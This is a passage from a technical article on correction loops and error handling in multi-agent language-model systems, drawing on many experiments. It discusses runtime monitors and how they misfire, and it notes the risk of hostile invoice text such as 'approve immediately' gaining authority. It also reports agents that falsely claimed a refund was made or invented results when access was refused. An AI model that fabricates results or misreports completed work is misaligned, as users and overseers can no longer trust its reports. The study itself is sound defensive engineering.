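where δ is the rate at which agents drop an error, β is how readily an agent adopts an error from a message, and ρ(A) measures how densely the agents are connected. Errors grow when βρ(A) is greater than δ. If three agents all read one another, ρ(A) is 2. With β at 20% and δ at 30%, each round multiplies the errors by 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1. In this model, a good correction loop works by raising δ. A bad one also adds errors of its own, which the equation leaves out.

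In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations. Teams failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents. Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, and that a central coordinator reduces this to 4.4 times. These larger figures are estimates of the extra work caused by coordination failures, and Kim and colleagues derived them from the text the agents produced.

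The 17.2 figure also can't measure errors passing from one agent to another, because the independent agents never read each other's outputs. A final step only joined their results. These teams failed 63% of their tasks on average, compared with 53% for a single agent. Once Kim and colleagues controlled for other features of the teams, such as efficiency, the amplification factor had no significant relationship with performance.

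### Why repeated correction has a ceiling

A small rate of spoiled outputs adds up over a long task. In the earlier example, the loop spoiled 18 of 900 sound outputs, or 2%. If each step carries the same independent risk, the chance that the loop introduces at least one error in a run of 20 sound steps is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

The loop can also revise the same outputs more than once. Let s be the share of outputs that are right, and suppose that each pass repairs a share r of the wrong ones and spoils a share d of the right ones. After one pass, the share of right outputs is

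s′ = s(1 − d) + (1 − s)r.

This share stops changing when the pass spoils as many outputs as it repairs, so that sd = (1 − s)r. Solving for s gives

s* = r / (r + d).

Each pass multiplies the distance between the success rate and s* by 1 − r − d. s* is the success rate at the break-even point from earlier, where the failure rate is d / (r + d). A pass raises a success rate that starts below s* and lowers one that starts above it.

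The ALFWorld pilot by Vasudev and colleagues had an r of about 12% and a d of about 56%, which puts s* at 17.6%. The table shows what would happen if those rates applied to every pass:

| Starting point | After one pass | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7% (the pilot agent) | 15.4% | 16.9% | 17.4% |
| 57.0% (the same model on HotPotQA) | 30.2% | 21.7% | 18.9% |

Both starting points end up near the same low success rate, which is an improvement for the weak one and a large drop for the strong one. In the second row, the success rate would eventually fall by 39 points, 27 of them on the first pass. Even after the rate settles, each further pass would spoil about 10% of all outputs and repair another 10%.

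Better rates raise the limit considerably. The correction agent that repaired 30% of faulty outputs and spoiled 10% of sound ones would settle at 75% sound outputs. With the acceptance check from the previous section, which lowered those rates to 27% and 2%, it would settle at 93%.

These are illustrations rather than forecasts, because the pilot's rates came from whole runs in which a loop could intervene, not from repeated passes over finished outputs. The second row also applies those rates to a different task. Both rows assume that the rates stay constant, but easy errors are likely to be fixed first, which would lower r on later passes, and right answers that survive one review may be less likely to be changed in the next, which would lower d.

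The history can also affect r. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B solved 52% of the AIME problems from scratch but only 19% when given a wrong draft. A correction agent like this would repair fewer errors by revising than by starting again. When Cheng and colleagues had the same model repeatedly refine its own solutions, its accuracy gradually declined, while a majority vote over separate attempts became more accurate. Constant rates would also produce this decline if the model started above its ceiling, so the decline doesn't prove that the rates worsened from pass to pass.

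In other experiments with repeated correction, performance plateaued more often than it collapsed. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025), extra rounds did not consistently raise accuracy for any model size or prompt. Open-ended answers often improved in the first one or two rounds and then drifted in meaning, while multiple-choice answers changed little, whether they were right or wrong.

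### One exchange between two models

Sakib and Das published counts of repaired and spoiled answers in June 2026, which makes it possible to work out both rates. They used multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity, machine learning and networking. Two fairly small models, Phi-3 (14 billion parameters) and Gemma-2 (9 billion), answered separately. Each then read the other's reasoning and answered again. The number of questions in each subject follows from the published percentages:

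| Questions | Model | Right before | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity (58) | Phi-3 | 35 | 20 of 23 | 1 of 35 | 54 |
| Cybersecurity (58) | Gemma-2 | 51 | 5 of 7 | 2 of 51 | 54 |
| Machine learning (110) | Phi-3 | 104 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 104 | 108 |
| Machine learning (110) | Gemma-2 | 105 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 105 | 107 |
| Networking (98) | Phi-3 | 82 | 11 of 16 | 3 of 82 | 90 |
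| Networking (98) | Gemma-2 | 89 | 5 of 9 | 6 of 89 | 88 |

The exchange helped in five of the six cases. The exception was Gemma-2 on networking, which corrected more than half of its wrong answers and changed only 7% of its right answers to wrong ones, but still ended with one fewer right answer. At those rates, the exchange helps only when initial accuracy is below about 89%, and Gemma-2 started at 91%.

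A third model, Llama 3.2, then produced a final answer from both revised answers and the original reasoning. On cybersecurity it got one more question right than either revised set, and on machine learning it matched the better of the two. On networking it got 87 right, fewer than Phi-3's 90 or Gemma-2's 88. Differences this small could easily be chance, but the extra review didn't guarantee an improvement.

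Sakib and Das propose monitoring agents at runtime by measuring how much two agents' reasoning differs, but they report no results for that measure as a detector. In their experiment, the models reconsidered every question, and no later agent acted on the answers. The experiment therefore measures how often an exchange turns a right answer into a wrong one, but not how far the error would spread.

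### A false correction becomes a premise

Suppose the loop wrongly replaces the invoice reader's $1,000 with $10,000, and the approver accepts it. The wrong figure now appears in two messages, so a detector that compares the reader's line with the approval will find no mismatch.

An experiment in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) comes close to this situation. Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, processed and numbered a long series of records. Left alone, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to one number in the model's history and changed nothing else. In all 20 runs, the count was still off by 10 between 16 and 20 steps later. When a reminder of the true count came before every later message, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps.

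This effectively replaces a true value with a false one, and nothing in the history shows the change. So experiments have measured how often a wrong value persists, at least for one small model on a task that requires carrying a number forward. Any claim that a real correction agent's false corrections persist as often is an inference. An approver that can see the quantity and price could recalculate the total, but the agents in the failed runs described earlier seldom used such evidence.

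### An intervention leads to more interventions

An agent that receives a warning may abandon a sound approach and try another. The new approach may introduce new errors, and a detector may flag the sudden change itself, which makes the loop intervene again.

Vasudev and colleagues observed parts of this sequence, including the repeated interventions in the "gweilo" run, but they did not test whether the first intervention caused the later flags. A developer could test this by copying each run when an output is flagged, intervening in only one of the two copies, and comparing the number of later flags in each.

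Even text that contains no criticism can disrupt an agent. When Serval inserted an irrelevant passage before every message, the counter that had never failed went wrong in all 20 runs. The same happened with a list of record codes that the model had already seen. Repeating the rules of the task broke the counter in 6 of 8 runs. A loop that adds a notice at every step could therefore cause errors even if every notice is accurate, so developers should test harmless notices before blaming the content of the corrections.

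Repeated failures can also reinforce themselves. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied agents built on small models, which tend to repeat a tool call that has just failed. When the same call had failed twice, the tendency grew by 3.33 nats, or a factor of about 28. Rewriting the error message made almost no difference, but a message that repeated the failed call, as many programming tools do by default, roughly doubled the likelihood of another repetition. A loop that responds to a failed call by asking the agent to try again may fill the history with examples of the same failure.

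### The detector and the correction agent share a blind spot

Suppose a European supplier writes an invoice total as "1.000", meaning one thousand. The invoice reader records it correctly, but the detector model reads it as one and flags the output. If the correction agent runs on the same model, it may well make the same mistake and change the total to $1. An acceptance check by the same model could then approve the change. The history would show three judgements that look separate but come from one misreading.

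The ceiling formula shows how much this could matter. The acceptance check raised the limit from 75% to 93% because it accepted only 20% of the spoiled outputs. If the check shares the correction agent's blind spots and accepts 80% of them, d rises from 2% to 8% and the limit falls to

0.27 / (0.27 + 0.08) ≈ 77%,

barely better than having no check.

*ExeCRE* (2026), which compares methods that revise code repeatedly, offers some suggestive evidence from programming. One method, ConTested, was less accurate than the unrevised code throughout, and it also produced feedback on many programs that were already correct. In this comparison, the same model wrote and modified ConTested's tests, whereas the original design relied on a stronger model or a person to refine them. *ExeCRE* suggests this difference as a possible reason for the poor result but did not run the comparison that would confirm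 it. Shared blind spots therefore remain a plausible explanation that has little direct measurement to support it.

### The detector reads a history that the loop has edited

After the loop replaces a message, a detector such as MASC's has to predict the next step from text that a correction agent wrote. The detector's training data contained no such edits.

A correction agent may write in a different style from the original agent, which could make later steps look unusual and raise their scores. Or it may write smoother, more typical text than the original agent, which could lower the scores of steps that build on a false correction. In either case, a threshold chosen on unedited runs would no longer produce the same share of false flags.

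GUARDIAN partly addresses the problem. Its detector keeps training as the conversation goes on, and the system removes agents it has identified as faulty before the next round of training, so the detector adapts to the altered team. But if the system removes a sound agent by mistake, the detector then trains on a history without that agent's contributions and may start to treat the remaining agents' error as normal.

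This is the least tested of the four ways a loop can multiply mistakes. The MASC results don't measure how detection changes after an edit. A simple test would score the same correct steps twice, once with the original history and once with a corrected one.

### When to stop correcting

The simplest safeguard is a cap on the number of passes, and the evidence favours a low cap because later passes tend to add little. In *LUCID* (2026), which corrects labels on reasoning steps rather than agents' outputs, the first round produced over 99% of the total improvement when the system had at least 1,000 labelled examples. With only 200, the second and third rounds made the results slightly worse.

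The best cap on correction rounds depends on the model. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), DeepSeek corrected 20% of its errors in the first round and gained almost nothing after that, while GPT-3.5 and Claude kept improving through the third round, reaching 68% and 61%. The paper's explanation is that weaker models make more calculation slips, which are easy to find on a second look. These rates cover only answers that were initially wrong, so they do not show how many right answers the extra rounds may have spoiled.

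A cap also can't make up for bad rates. With r at 12% and d at 56%, a single pass would still reduce a 57% success rate to 30%. Limiting passes per output is not enough for a long task either, since a loop that revises each output only once could still intervene at every step. Vasudev and colleagues limited their critic to three interventions per run, which at least bounds the total disruption.

A better rule is to revise an output a second time only if there is new evidence, such as a recalculation, a document, a failed test or a fresh tool result. A second flag from the same detector on the same text is not new evidence, because it repeats a judgement the loop has already acted on.

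Asking a model to reconsider without giving it evidence can make its answers less accurate. This is clearest in older models, and current ones may be steadier. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) challenged ten models on their answers in 67,640 short conversations. The models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17 points on average. It fell by 8 points after "Are you sure?" and by 23 after "I don't think so, are you sure?", although neither gave the model any reason to change its mind. Every model was more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, but accuracy still fell because the models had started with more right answers than wrong ones.

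Telling a model to recheck its earlier work doesn't solve the problem either. Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their previous total before each new turn of the running-sum task. This helped the Gemma3 models early on, but the extra text filled their context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. Showing a model only its most recent turns worked better. That is safe when the model needs only the latest total to continue, but an approver who sees only the latest messages might not see the invoice.

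The loop should also stop when versions alternate. If the total goes from $1,000 to $10,000 and back to $1,000, the correction agent is revising the total without new information. The harness can detect this with little computation by comparing each version with stored earlier ones, as long as it treats "$1,000" and "1000 dollars" as the same. It then needs an outside check to choose between the versions.

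The alternation rule is a reasonable but untested precaution, and it catches only some harmful sequences. *Know When to Stop* (2026) defines answer drift as reaching the right answer at some point but finishing with a wrong one. A model can drift from $1,000 to $10,000 to $100 without returning to an earlier version. The definition requires knowing the right answer, so it is useful in training and testing but can't serve as a live stopping rule.

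When no automatic check can resolve a conflict between versions, the loop should hand over to a person. The handover is most useful if that person sees the original output, every revision and the underlying evidence. Someone who sees only the latest version and the detector's score is likely to repeat the loop's mistake. In the invoice example, the reviewer should open the invoice itself before the payer acts.

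Even after a person supplies the right answer, the model can go wrong again. In another of Serval's experiments, irrelevant text before every message kept disrupting the model's count, and the model got one accurate reminder after its first error. Of the 15 runs with an error, four recovered and stayed correct to the end, four recovered but later went wrong again, and five never recovered. The remaining two either recovered only briefly or ended too soon to tell. When the reminder appeared before every message, none of the 20 runs had a counting error. The loop should therefore keep checking the steps that follow a human correction, especially any that use the corrected figure.

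## Ways to write a correction into the history

After a correction agent revises an output, the loop can replace the original in the shared history, keep it and add a message after it, or remove it. Later agents read different text in each case, and experiments with failed tool calls show that they can act very differently as a result.

### Four forms of write-back

Suppose the loop catches the invoice reader's $10,000 total before the approver sees it. The harness has four options:

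| Form | What the history shows |
|---|---|
| Replacement | Invoice reader: 40 units at $25, total $1,000 |
| Appended correction | Invoice reader: 40 units at $25, total $10,000. Reviewer: 40 × 25 is 1,000, so the total is $1,000 |
| Deletion with a note | Note: the first total failed an arithmetic check |
| Silent deletion | Nothing from the invoice reader |

Both kinds of deletion leave the history without a total, so the invoice reader has to try again before the approver can act.

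Replacement gives the approver the simplest history, with only one total to read. It also leaves no wrong figure or faulty reasoning to copy, which matters because of self-conditioning. But as with MASC, if the revision is bad, the original is no longer in the history.

Appending a correction keeps the original error in the history. Ji (2025), in *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, recommends leaving failed actions there because "erasing failure removes evidence" that the model could learn from. The advice comes from building the agent product Manus, and Ji gives no measurements to support it.

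Replacing a failed output with a note lets the agent know that something failed without leaving the failed text for it to copy. Silent deletion gives the agent a clean start, but it won't know that it has already tried once.

The choice between replacing and appending depends on how well later agents choose when they can see both versions. In the earlier example, the loop repaired 18 outputs and spoiled 18 per 1,000 steps, so replacement produced no net gain. Suppose later agents adopt 90% of the good revisions and 60% of the bad ones, and otherwise use the original. Appending would then repair 16.2 outputs and spoil 10.8, a net gain of 5.4.

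The advantage disappears if the loop checks its revisions well. With the acceptance check from earlier, which left about 16 good revisions and 4 bad ones, replacement gains 12.6 outputs and appending gains 12.4. Keeping the original is therefore mainly insurance against bad revisions. (The 90% and 60% are illustrative, and none of the experiments below measures them.)

### The argument for a clean start

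Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, sets out a mathematical case for clearing a failed attempt before trying again. In this model, an attempt succeeds with probability p₀ if the history is clean and p₁ if it contains an earlier failure. The chance of success within K attempts is

1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)ᴷ⁻¹ if the failures stay, and

1 − (1 − p₀)ᴷ if the harness clears them.

Clearing always wins in this model, but only because Yang assumes that p₁ is lower than p₀.

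The evidence for that assumption is one result published by the company Verdent. Its coding agent solved 76.1% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, on the first attempt and 81.2% within three attempts. Three independent attempts, each with a 76.1% chance of success, would have solved 98.6%. Yang attributes the difference to the failed attempts in the history and calculates that p₁ must be 11.3%.

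This fits the data almost perfectly because Yang solved for one unknown using one figure. A simpler explanation is that the tasks left after a failed attempt are the hard ones. Yang's own comparison supports this. An agent called USEagent started every attempt afresh and solved 49.5% of its tasks within five attempts, compared with the 86.7% expected if attempts were independent. That shortfall is larger than Verdent's, and old failures in the history can't have caused it. Yang accepts that differences in difficulty explain the USEagent result, but they could explain much of the Verdent result too.

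### Why silent deletion can repeat the mistake

Gumaan measured the effect of a recorded failure more directly in *Feedback That Backfires*, using six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The models worked in a simulated office, with tools for tasks such as finding a contact or writing a file. Gumaan fixed a point at which a particular call would fail, then compared how likely each model was to write that call before and after the harness recorded the failure. The average probability of the failed call, among four candidates, rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

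Most of the effect remained when Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, so misunderstanding the message does not fully explain it. The presence of the call's text accounted for 83% of the effect. Describing the failure without quoting the call removed 76% of the effect. A bare note that attempt 1 had failed worked at least as well, so the benefit came from removing the call's text.

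This seems to favour deletion, but the results were quite different when a model made its own choices. Gumaan ran Qwen2.5-0.5B on 24 tasks with several ways of handling failed calls:

| What the harness did | Failed calls that exactly repeated an earlier one | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and the error | 31% | 10 of 24 |
| Kept both and told the model not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 14 of 24 |
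| Replaced the call with a description of the failure | 16% | 8 of 24 |
| Deleted the call and the error silently | 80% | 8 of 24 |
| Kept both and blocked the model from writing the same call | 8% | 10 of 24 |

Silent deletion did worst because it restored the history to what it was before the mistake. The model always chose its most likely next word, so the same history produced the same call. A model that picks its words with some randomness would repeat the call less often, but a retry still needs something new in the history, preferably not another copy of the failed call.

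The description and the block both reduced repeated calls, but the model did not solve more tasks with either. The instruction not to repeat calls was associated with more solved tasks, but Gumaan could not identify why. Part of the problem was that in 18% of its actions the model wrote ordinary prose when it needed to call a tool, which no form of write-back fixes.

Larger models react differently to a recorded failure. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) repeated Gumaan's measurement on models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The record usually made the model less likely to repeat the failed call, and made it more likely to do so in only about 12% of cases.

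Capable models can still repeat the same call. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) reports that Gemini-3-Flash, choosing one step at a time, made the same call with the same arguments more than once in 30–45% of tasks on two datasets, often right after a failed or empty result. Planning all the calls in advance cut the rate to 1.9% on one dataset and 5.9% on the other. The comparison changed the planning method but not the form of the record, so it can't show whether the recorded call caused the repetition.

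### The same guidance in different places

In their main experiments, Woo and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of ways to tell an agent about a failure. They tested 13 open models in conversations where a tool call had just failed. The model was supposed to repeat the call if the failure was temporary, correct the value if the error message identified a wrong one, and stop and tell the user if the failure was permanent, for example because access was denied.

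For each kind of failure, they wrote one sentence of guidance stating what to do. They then delivered it in different forms:

| Form | Failed call and its error | Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Kept | None |
| C1 | Kept | At the end of the tool's error message |
| C2 | Removed | In a note at the end of the last remaining message, if that is a user message |
| C3 | Kept | In a note in a new user message after the failure |
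| C4 | Removed | In a note in a new user message |

C2, C3 and C4 use the same note, which also describes the failed call and the error. C1 and C3 are appended corrections, while C2 and C4 are deletions with a note. The experiments did not test replacement or silent deletion.

After a temporary failure, the models repeated the call this often:

| Model | C0 | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 8% | 100% |
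| Gemma 4 12B | 12% | 23% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30% | 97% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 42% | 78% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 98% | 100% |

Without guidance, most of these models avoided a call that would have worked, the opposite problem from Gumaan's. For some, guidance inside the tool message barely helped, while the same sentence in a note from the user's side of the conversation worked every time. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of position, since C2 also restates the error and removes the original. It also measures whether the models follow guidance, not whether they can work out the right response themselves.

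The note without guidance was risky because models that had it were less likely to stop after a permanent failure. Qwen2.5-7B stopped every time when it had the original error, but only 30% of the time when it had the note. For Qwen3-8B, the rate fell from 100% to 60%. A correction should therefore include what to do next as well as what went wrong.

Removing the failed call had a much worse effect on the Llama models, even with guidance. After a permanent failure, Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped in 95% of cases with the history left unchanged (C0), in 2% with the failed exchange removed (C2), and in 100% with the exchange kept and a new user message added (C3).

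Stronger wording did not solve this. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B did not stop in any of 60 conversations with the failed exchange removed, even when the harness added "Do not call any tool again." It stopped in 59 of 60 when the exchange was kept and a new user message followed it. The new message was not enough by itself, since the model also never stopped under C4. It apparently needed both its own failed call in the history and a new turn after it.

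Averaged over all models and kinds of failure, C3, which keeps the failed exchange, beat C2, which doesn't, by 3.9 percentage points in Woo and colleagues' first group of models (up to 35 billion parameters) and by 5.3 points in their second group of larger models. Nearly all of the advantage came from Llama. Without Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, the differences were −0.1 and −0.2 points, respectively. Qwen2.5-7B did 2.8 points worse with C3. For most models, keeping the failed exchange made hardly any difference. Keeping it is still the safer default when a developer hasn't tested the model, because the losses from C3 were small and the losses from C2 were sometimes very large.

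Those conversations were short and artificial. Woo and colleagues also inserted failures at 30 points in six real coding sessions. Qwen3.6-27B took the right action in 58% of cases with the failed exchange kept and 46% with it removed. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the rates were 56% and 51%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With no guidance, the models took the right action in less than a quarter of cases. If responses with extra calls are counted as wrong, the 12-point gap for Qwen3.6-27B shrinks to about 7 points, which could also be due to chance.

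### Whether better delivery completes more tasks

Woo and colleagues built C3 into an inference engine, the software that runs a model and prepares its input. The engine had to recognise and classify each failure by itself. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of deliberate tool failures, C3 raised the success rate after visible errors by 14.2 points for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for two with 32 and 70 billion.

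Part of this gain comes from ToolMaze's scoring rules, which favor the actions that the guidance recommends. A run with a temporary fault can pass only if the model calls the failed tool again, and a run with a permanent fault passes if the model stops.

C3 made no measurable difference on Loud/Quiet, which has 24 longer tasks and scores the final state of the environment. Scores changed by −1.1 points for the smaller models and +0.5 for the larger ones. Woo and colleagues suggest that one better step may not change how a long task ends. The engine also gave no guidance when a tool was missing, because it treated that error as ambiguous.

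Accurate information about the fault seems to matter more than where it appears. On ToolMaze, the engine gave the right guidance for 29.8% of visible errors, the wrong guidance for 3.9%, and none for the rest. A comparison system that knew the exact kind of every fault beat it by 16.8 points with the smaller models and 18.5 with the larger ones, even though it put its guidance in the tool message, which had generally been the weaker position. This suggests improving how a correction loop diagnoses faults before changing where it places the guidance.

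A small test with a coding agent shows why stopping matters. The agent had to fetch data from a service that refused access. With C3, it reported the problem in all 12 runs and invented nothing. Without C3, it wrote a file of made-up results in 5 of 12 runs.

All these experiments concern failed tool calls, where the failure is seldom in doubt. But flagged text may be correct, so the history may need to preserve the original. The engine also showed its note only once, in the request right after the failure. But in the invoice case, the payer may read the total many steps after the correction, so the note has to stay in the history.

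### Whose words the correction appears to be

The harness also chooses the role label on a correction. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested how much this label matters. They planted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in an agent's own reasoning and kept only the tasks on which the agent did not correct it. They then asked the agent to audit its work. In some runs, they also repeated the claim word for word as a user message, a tool result or an entry in the system's memory.

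The table shows how often the agent explicitly rejected the claim. There were 30 tasks in each row:

| Model and task | Only in own reasoning | Repeated by user | Repeated by tool | Repeated in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 17% | 43% | 43% | 70% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, maths | 0% | 60% | 3% | 87% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, logic | 0% | 93% | 27% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, maths | 53% | 93% | 90% | 93% |
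| gpt-oss-20B, maths | 77% | 93% | 80% | 93% |

In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one outside label produced a statistically significant increase in how often agents rejected wrong claims. The best label in each of these 10 raised the rejection rate by 23 to 93 points. The two exceptions were gpt-oss-20B on maths and Qwen2.5-72B on another logic test, where the agents already rejected most wrong claims without help.

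Repetition explains only part of the effect. When Chen and colleagues repeated the claim inside Qwen2.5-72B's own reasoning, the rejection rate rose by 7 points. Setting the claim apart with brackets or a neutral tag added 17 to 23 points, and putting it in a system message labelled as memory added 53.

Final answers did not reliably improve. Qwen2.5-72B got 77% of the maths answers right when the claim appeared only in its reasoning and 80% when it also appeared in memory, while Llama-3.3-70B fell from 70% to 57%. None of the changes was statistically significant, though with 30 tasks the test could have missed moderate effects in either direction. The agents had often worked out the right answer without mentioning the planted mistake.

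An explicit rejection could still be useful in a team, because the approver can see the correction if the invoice reader writes that $10,000 was wrong. If the invoice reader just uses $1,000 in its later work, the wrong total stays in the history, where the approver can find it with no note that it was rejected. This is an inference, since Chen and colleagues tested single agents.

The same study also tested the opposite risk, that an agent would adopt a false claim. On maths problems that Qwen2.5-72B had solved correctly, the model adopted a planted claim in 83% of cases when the claim was in its own reasoning, but in at most 3.3% when the claim came from outside. Adding one sentence to the prompt, instructing the model to treat the memory as true and not to verify it, raised adoption from 3.3% to 70%.

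For a correction loop, each label has a different risk:

- The agent's own words are the least likely to face a challenge. MASC's replacement works this way, since the revision takes the place of the agent's output. That is convenient if the revision is right and dangerous if it is wrong.
- A user message gets more scrutiny as a claim, but the user role also has authority to give instructions. Woo and colleagues warn that copying a tool's error text into a user message could give hostile text that authority. A supplier's invoice might contain the words "approve immediately", so the correction should include only the figures it needs.
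- A memory entry also gets scrutiny by default, but loses it if the system prompt tells agents to trust whatever is in memory. Many developers would naturally write such an instruction.

The experiments used wrong claims, so they don't show how often an agent would reject a good correction under each label. A reasonable approach is to give the source and the evidence, and to ask for trust only when an independent check supports it. For example:

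"Note from the automatic reviewer: the invoice lists 40 units at $25 each, which comes to $1,000. This replaces the earlier total. Nobody has checked the quantity against the purchase order."

The approver can see from this what to do and how far the checking went. Not repeating the $10,000 figure is also a sensible precaution, because the small models readily copied text from their history.

### What agent frameworks do by default

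Most frameworks keep the error and add something to it. In October 2026, Woo and colleagues surveyed the documentation of several tools that developers use to build agents:

- OpenAI's Agents SDK turns a tool's error into a message for the model, and the developer can change the wording.
- Google's Agent Development Kit has a plugin that retries a failed tool up to three times, with guidance asking the model to reflect.
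- LangChain has components for handling tool errors and for retrying tools.
- Claude Code lets developers add their own text after a failed call.

Woo and colleagues found no controlled evaluation of any of these handlers. They also looked at four inference engines (vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp and Ollama) and two gateways that pass requests between applications and models. None of the six rewrote or annotated failed tool results.

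These defaults handle only errors that tools report. They don't run when a tool returns a wrong total without an error, or when an agent writes a wrong total, so a developer who wants to correct such outputs has to build the code that writes the correction into the history.

When frameworks delete parts of the history, it is usually to save space. LangChain's *ClearToolUsesEdit* removes old tool outputs once the history exceeds a limit, by default 100,000 tokens (the words and pieces of words that models process). It keeps the three most recent results and leaves a placeholder for the others. This is deletion with a note, but it is triggered by length rather than error, so it could remove the scanned invoice and keep the wrong total that the reader took from it. LangChain lets developers exempt particular tools, which makes sense for any tool that supplies source documents.

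### What it costs to edit old text

Each request to a model repeats the whole history. If a request begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one, the provider can save money by reusing its computation for that part, which is known as prompt caching. *Silent and Costly* (2026) reports that cached input costs about a tenth of the normal price and that caching cuts waiting time by up to 80%. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) found significant savings on all four models tested, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

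The saved text has to match exactly. Anthropic explains that a change anywhere in it means recomputing everything after the change. Ji notes that changing a single token is enough to cause this, and therefore recommends only adding to the end of the history.

Take a history of 50,000 tokens, at the prices Ji gave for Claude Sonnet in 2025: $3 per million tokens normally and $0.30 cached. Reading the whole history from the cache costs 1.5 cents. If the loop edits a message 5,000 tokens from the start, the other 45,000 tokens go back to full price:

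5,000 × $0.30/million + 45,000 × $3/million ≈ 13.7 cents.

That is about nine times as much for one request, plus any charge for saving the new version. Later requests can reuse the edited history, so a single correction is cheap, but a loop that edits an early message at every step would incur the higher price every time. The relative penalty has grown for some newer models. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists cached text at a twentieth of the normal price on Claude Opus 5.5 and a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.1.

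The amount of recomputation depends on how far back the edit is. MASC replaces an output before any later agent reads it, so very little later text has to be recomputed. Woo and colleagues found that, at the step after a failed call, keeping the failed exchange meant processing slightly more text than removing it, with medians of 1,081 and 965 tokens in the real coding sessions. Appending a correction therefore saves computation mainly when the loop finds the error late.

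Editing old messages can also make a request fail. Some models return a record of their reasoning, which the application must send back unchanged with the next request. Anthropic's *Context editing* warns that changing an earlier turn can invalidate the reasoning records in all later turns. For accounts created since August 31, 2026, the service rejects requests with invalid records unless the developer has chosen to let it drop them.

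A correction loop could limit these costs by appending the correction at first, then keeping only the corrected figure when the history is summarized. This would apply two suggestions from Anthropic's *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*, which are to add new system instructions as messages instead of editing the original prompt, and to save changes that would break the cache for moments when something else will break it anyway, such as compaction. Nobody seems to have tested this combination, and the model writing the summary could still pick the wrong figure.

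### What to record outside the history

Replacing or deleting an output destroys information that people need later. If the history shows only $1,000, a reviewer can't tell whether the invoice reader got it right, the correction agent fixed a wrong figure, or the correction agent replaced a correct figure with it.

A correction loop can give agents a clean history and keep a separate log for people. Anthropic's editing feature similarly clears old material just before the prompt reaches the model, while the application keeps the full history. The engine built by Woo and colleagues records every failure it detects, the rule it applied and whether it changed the conversation.

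A useful log entry needs at least six fields. This one assumes that the loop caught the error after the approver had acted:

| Field | Entry for the invoice |
|---|---|
| Original | 40 units at $25, total $10,000 |
| Revision | 40 units at $25, total $1,000 |
| Reason | 40 × 25 is 1,000; quantity and price match the invoice |
| Author | The correction agent, with its model and prompt version |
| Time | 14:05, after step 2 and before step 3 |
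| Steps that had read the original | Step 2 (approver) |

Keeping the original output lets the loop undo a false correction. The reason for the correction should include the evidence, not just the detector's score. Recording the correcting agent's model and prompt version makes it possible to find every other correction it made if it turns out to be unreliable.

If the history keeps both the original and the revision, a developer can also check a sample of entries and count how many outputs the loop fixed and how many it made worse.

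The last field, which shows who relied on the wrong total, is the easiest to leave out and probably the most useful in an emergency. The time alone doesn't show this, since a later agent may never have received the total. The harness can record which messages went into each step's input. For the invoice, the field shows that the approval needs another look before the payer acts.

The harness also has to trace the error through summaries and handoffs. If compaction copied the wrong total into a summary, every agent that read the summary also read the error, even if the original message was never in its input. Those agents may not have used the total, but knowing which ones read it narrows down the steps the loop has to check.

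## When the error has already had effects

Suppose the payer has already sent the $10,000 when the loop finds the invoice reader's mistake. The loop could rewrite all three agents' messages to show $1,000. The supplier would still have the extra $9,000, and an agent that later reads the history to close the month's accounts would have no reason to ask for it back.

Even without a correction loop, the history can differ from the actual state of the world. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes an airline agent that told a customer it had updated a reservation and refunded $686, when the database showed neither. On AppWorld, such false reports made up 75.8% of failures among agent designs that explicitly signal completion.

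Pakhomov and colleagues found a related mismatch in ordinary runs. In 393 (37%) of the 1,074 runs where agents declared their task finished, the environment still held a wrong value that a tool had confirmed saving. In two experiments published in November 2026, they tested what happens when a model takes over from a state like this.

### A true note and a false clean history

The first experiment used AgentCE-Bench, in which an agent uses tools to look up the right value for each slot in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, and then commits it. Pakhomov and colleagues froze 319 runs about two thirds of the way through, each after the agent had committed a wrong value. They made four versions of each history, all with the wrong value still in the grid, and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue from every version. They measured recovery as the share of the next unfinished or wrongly filled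 slots, usually three, that held the right value at the end.

| Version of the history | What the model sees | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The agent's wrong action | 50% |
| Neutral note | The wrong action, then a user message with no useful content | 51% |
| Truthful note | The wrong action, then a user message that identifies it, gives the right value and warns that the grid still holds the wrong one | 66% |
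| False action | The agent's action, rewritten as if it had committed the right value | 44% |

The truthful note raised recovery by 15.2 points compared with a neutral note of the same length, while the false action lowered it by 6.4 points compared with the original history. The two effects differ by 21.6 points (95% interval 18.2 to 25.1), and the gap appeared in both models.

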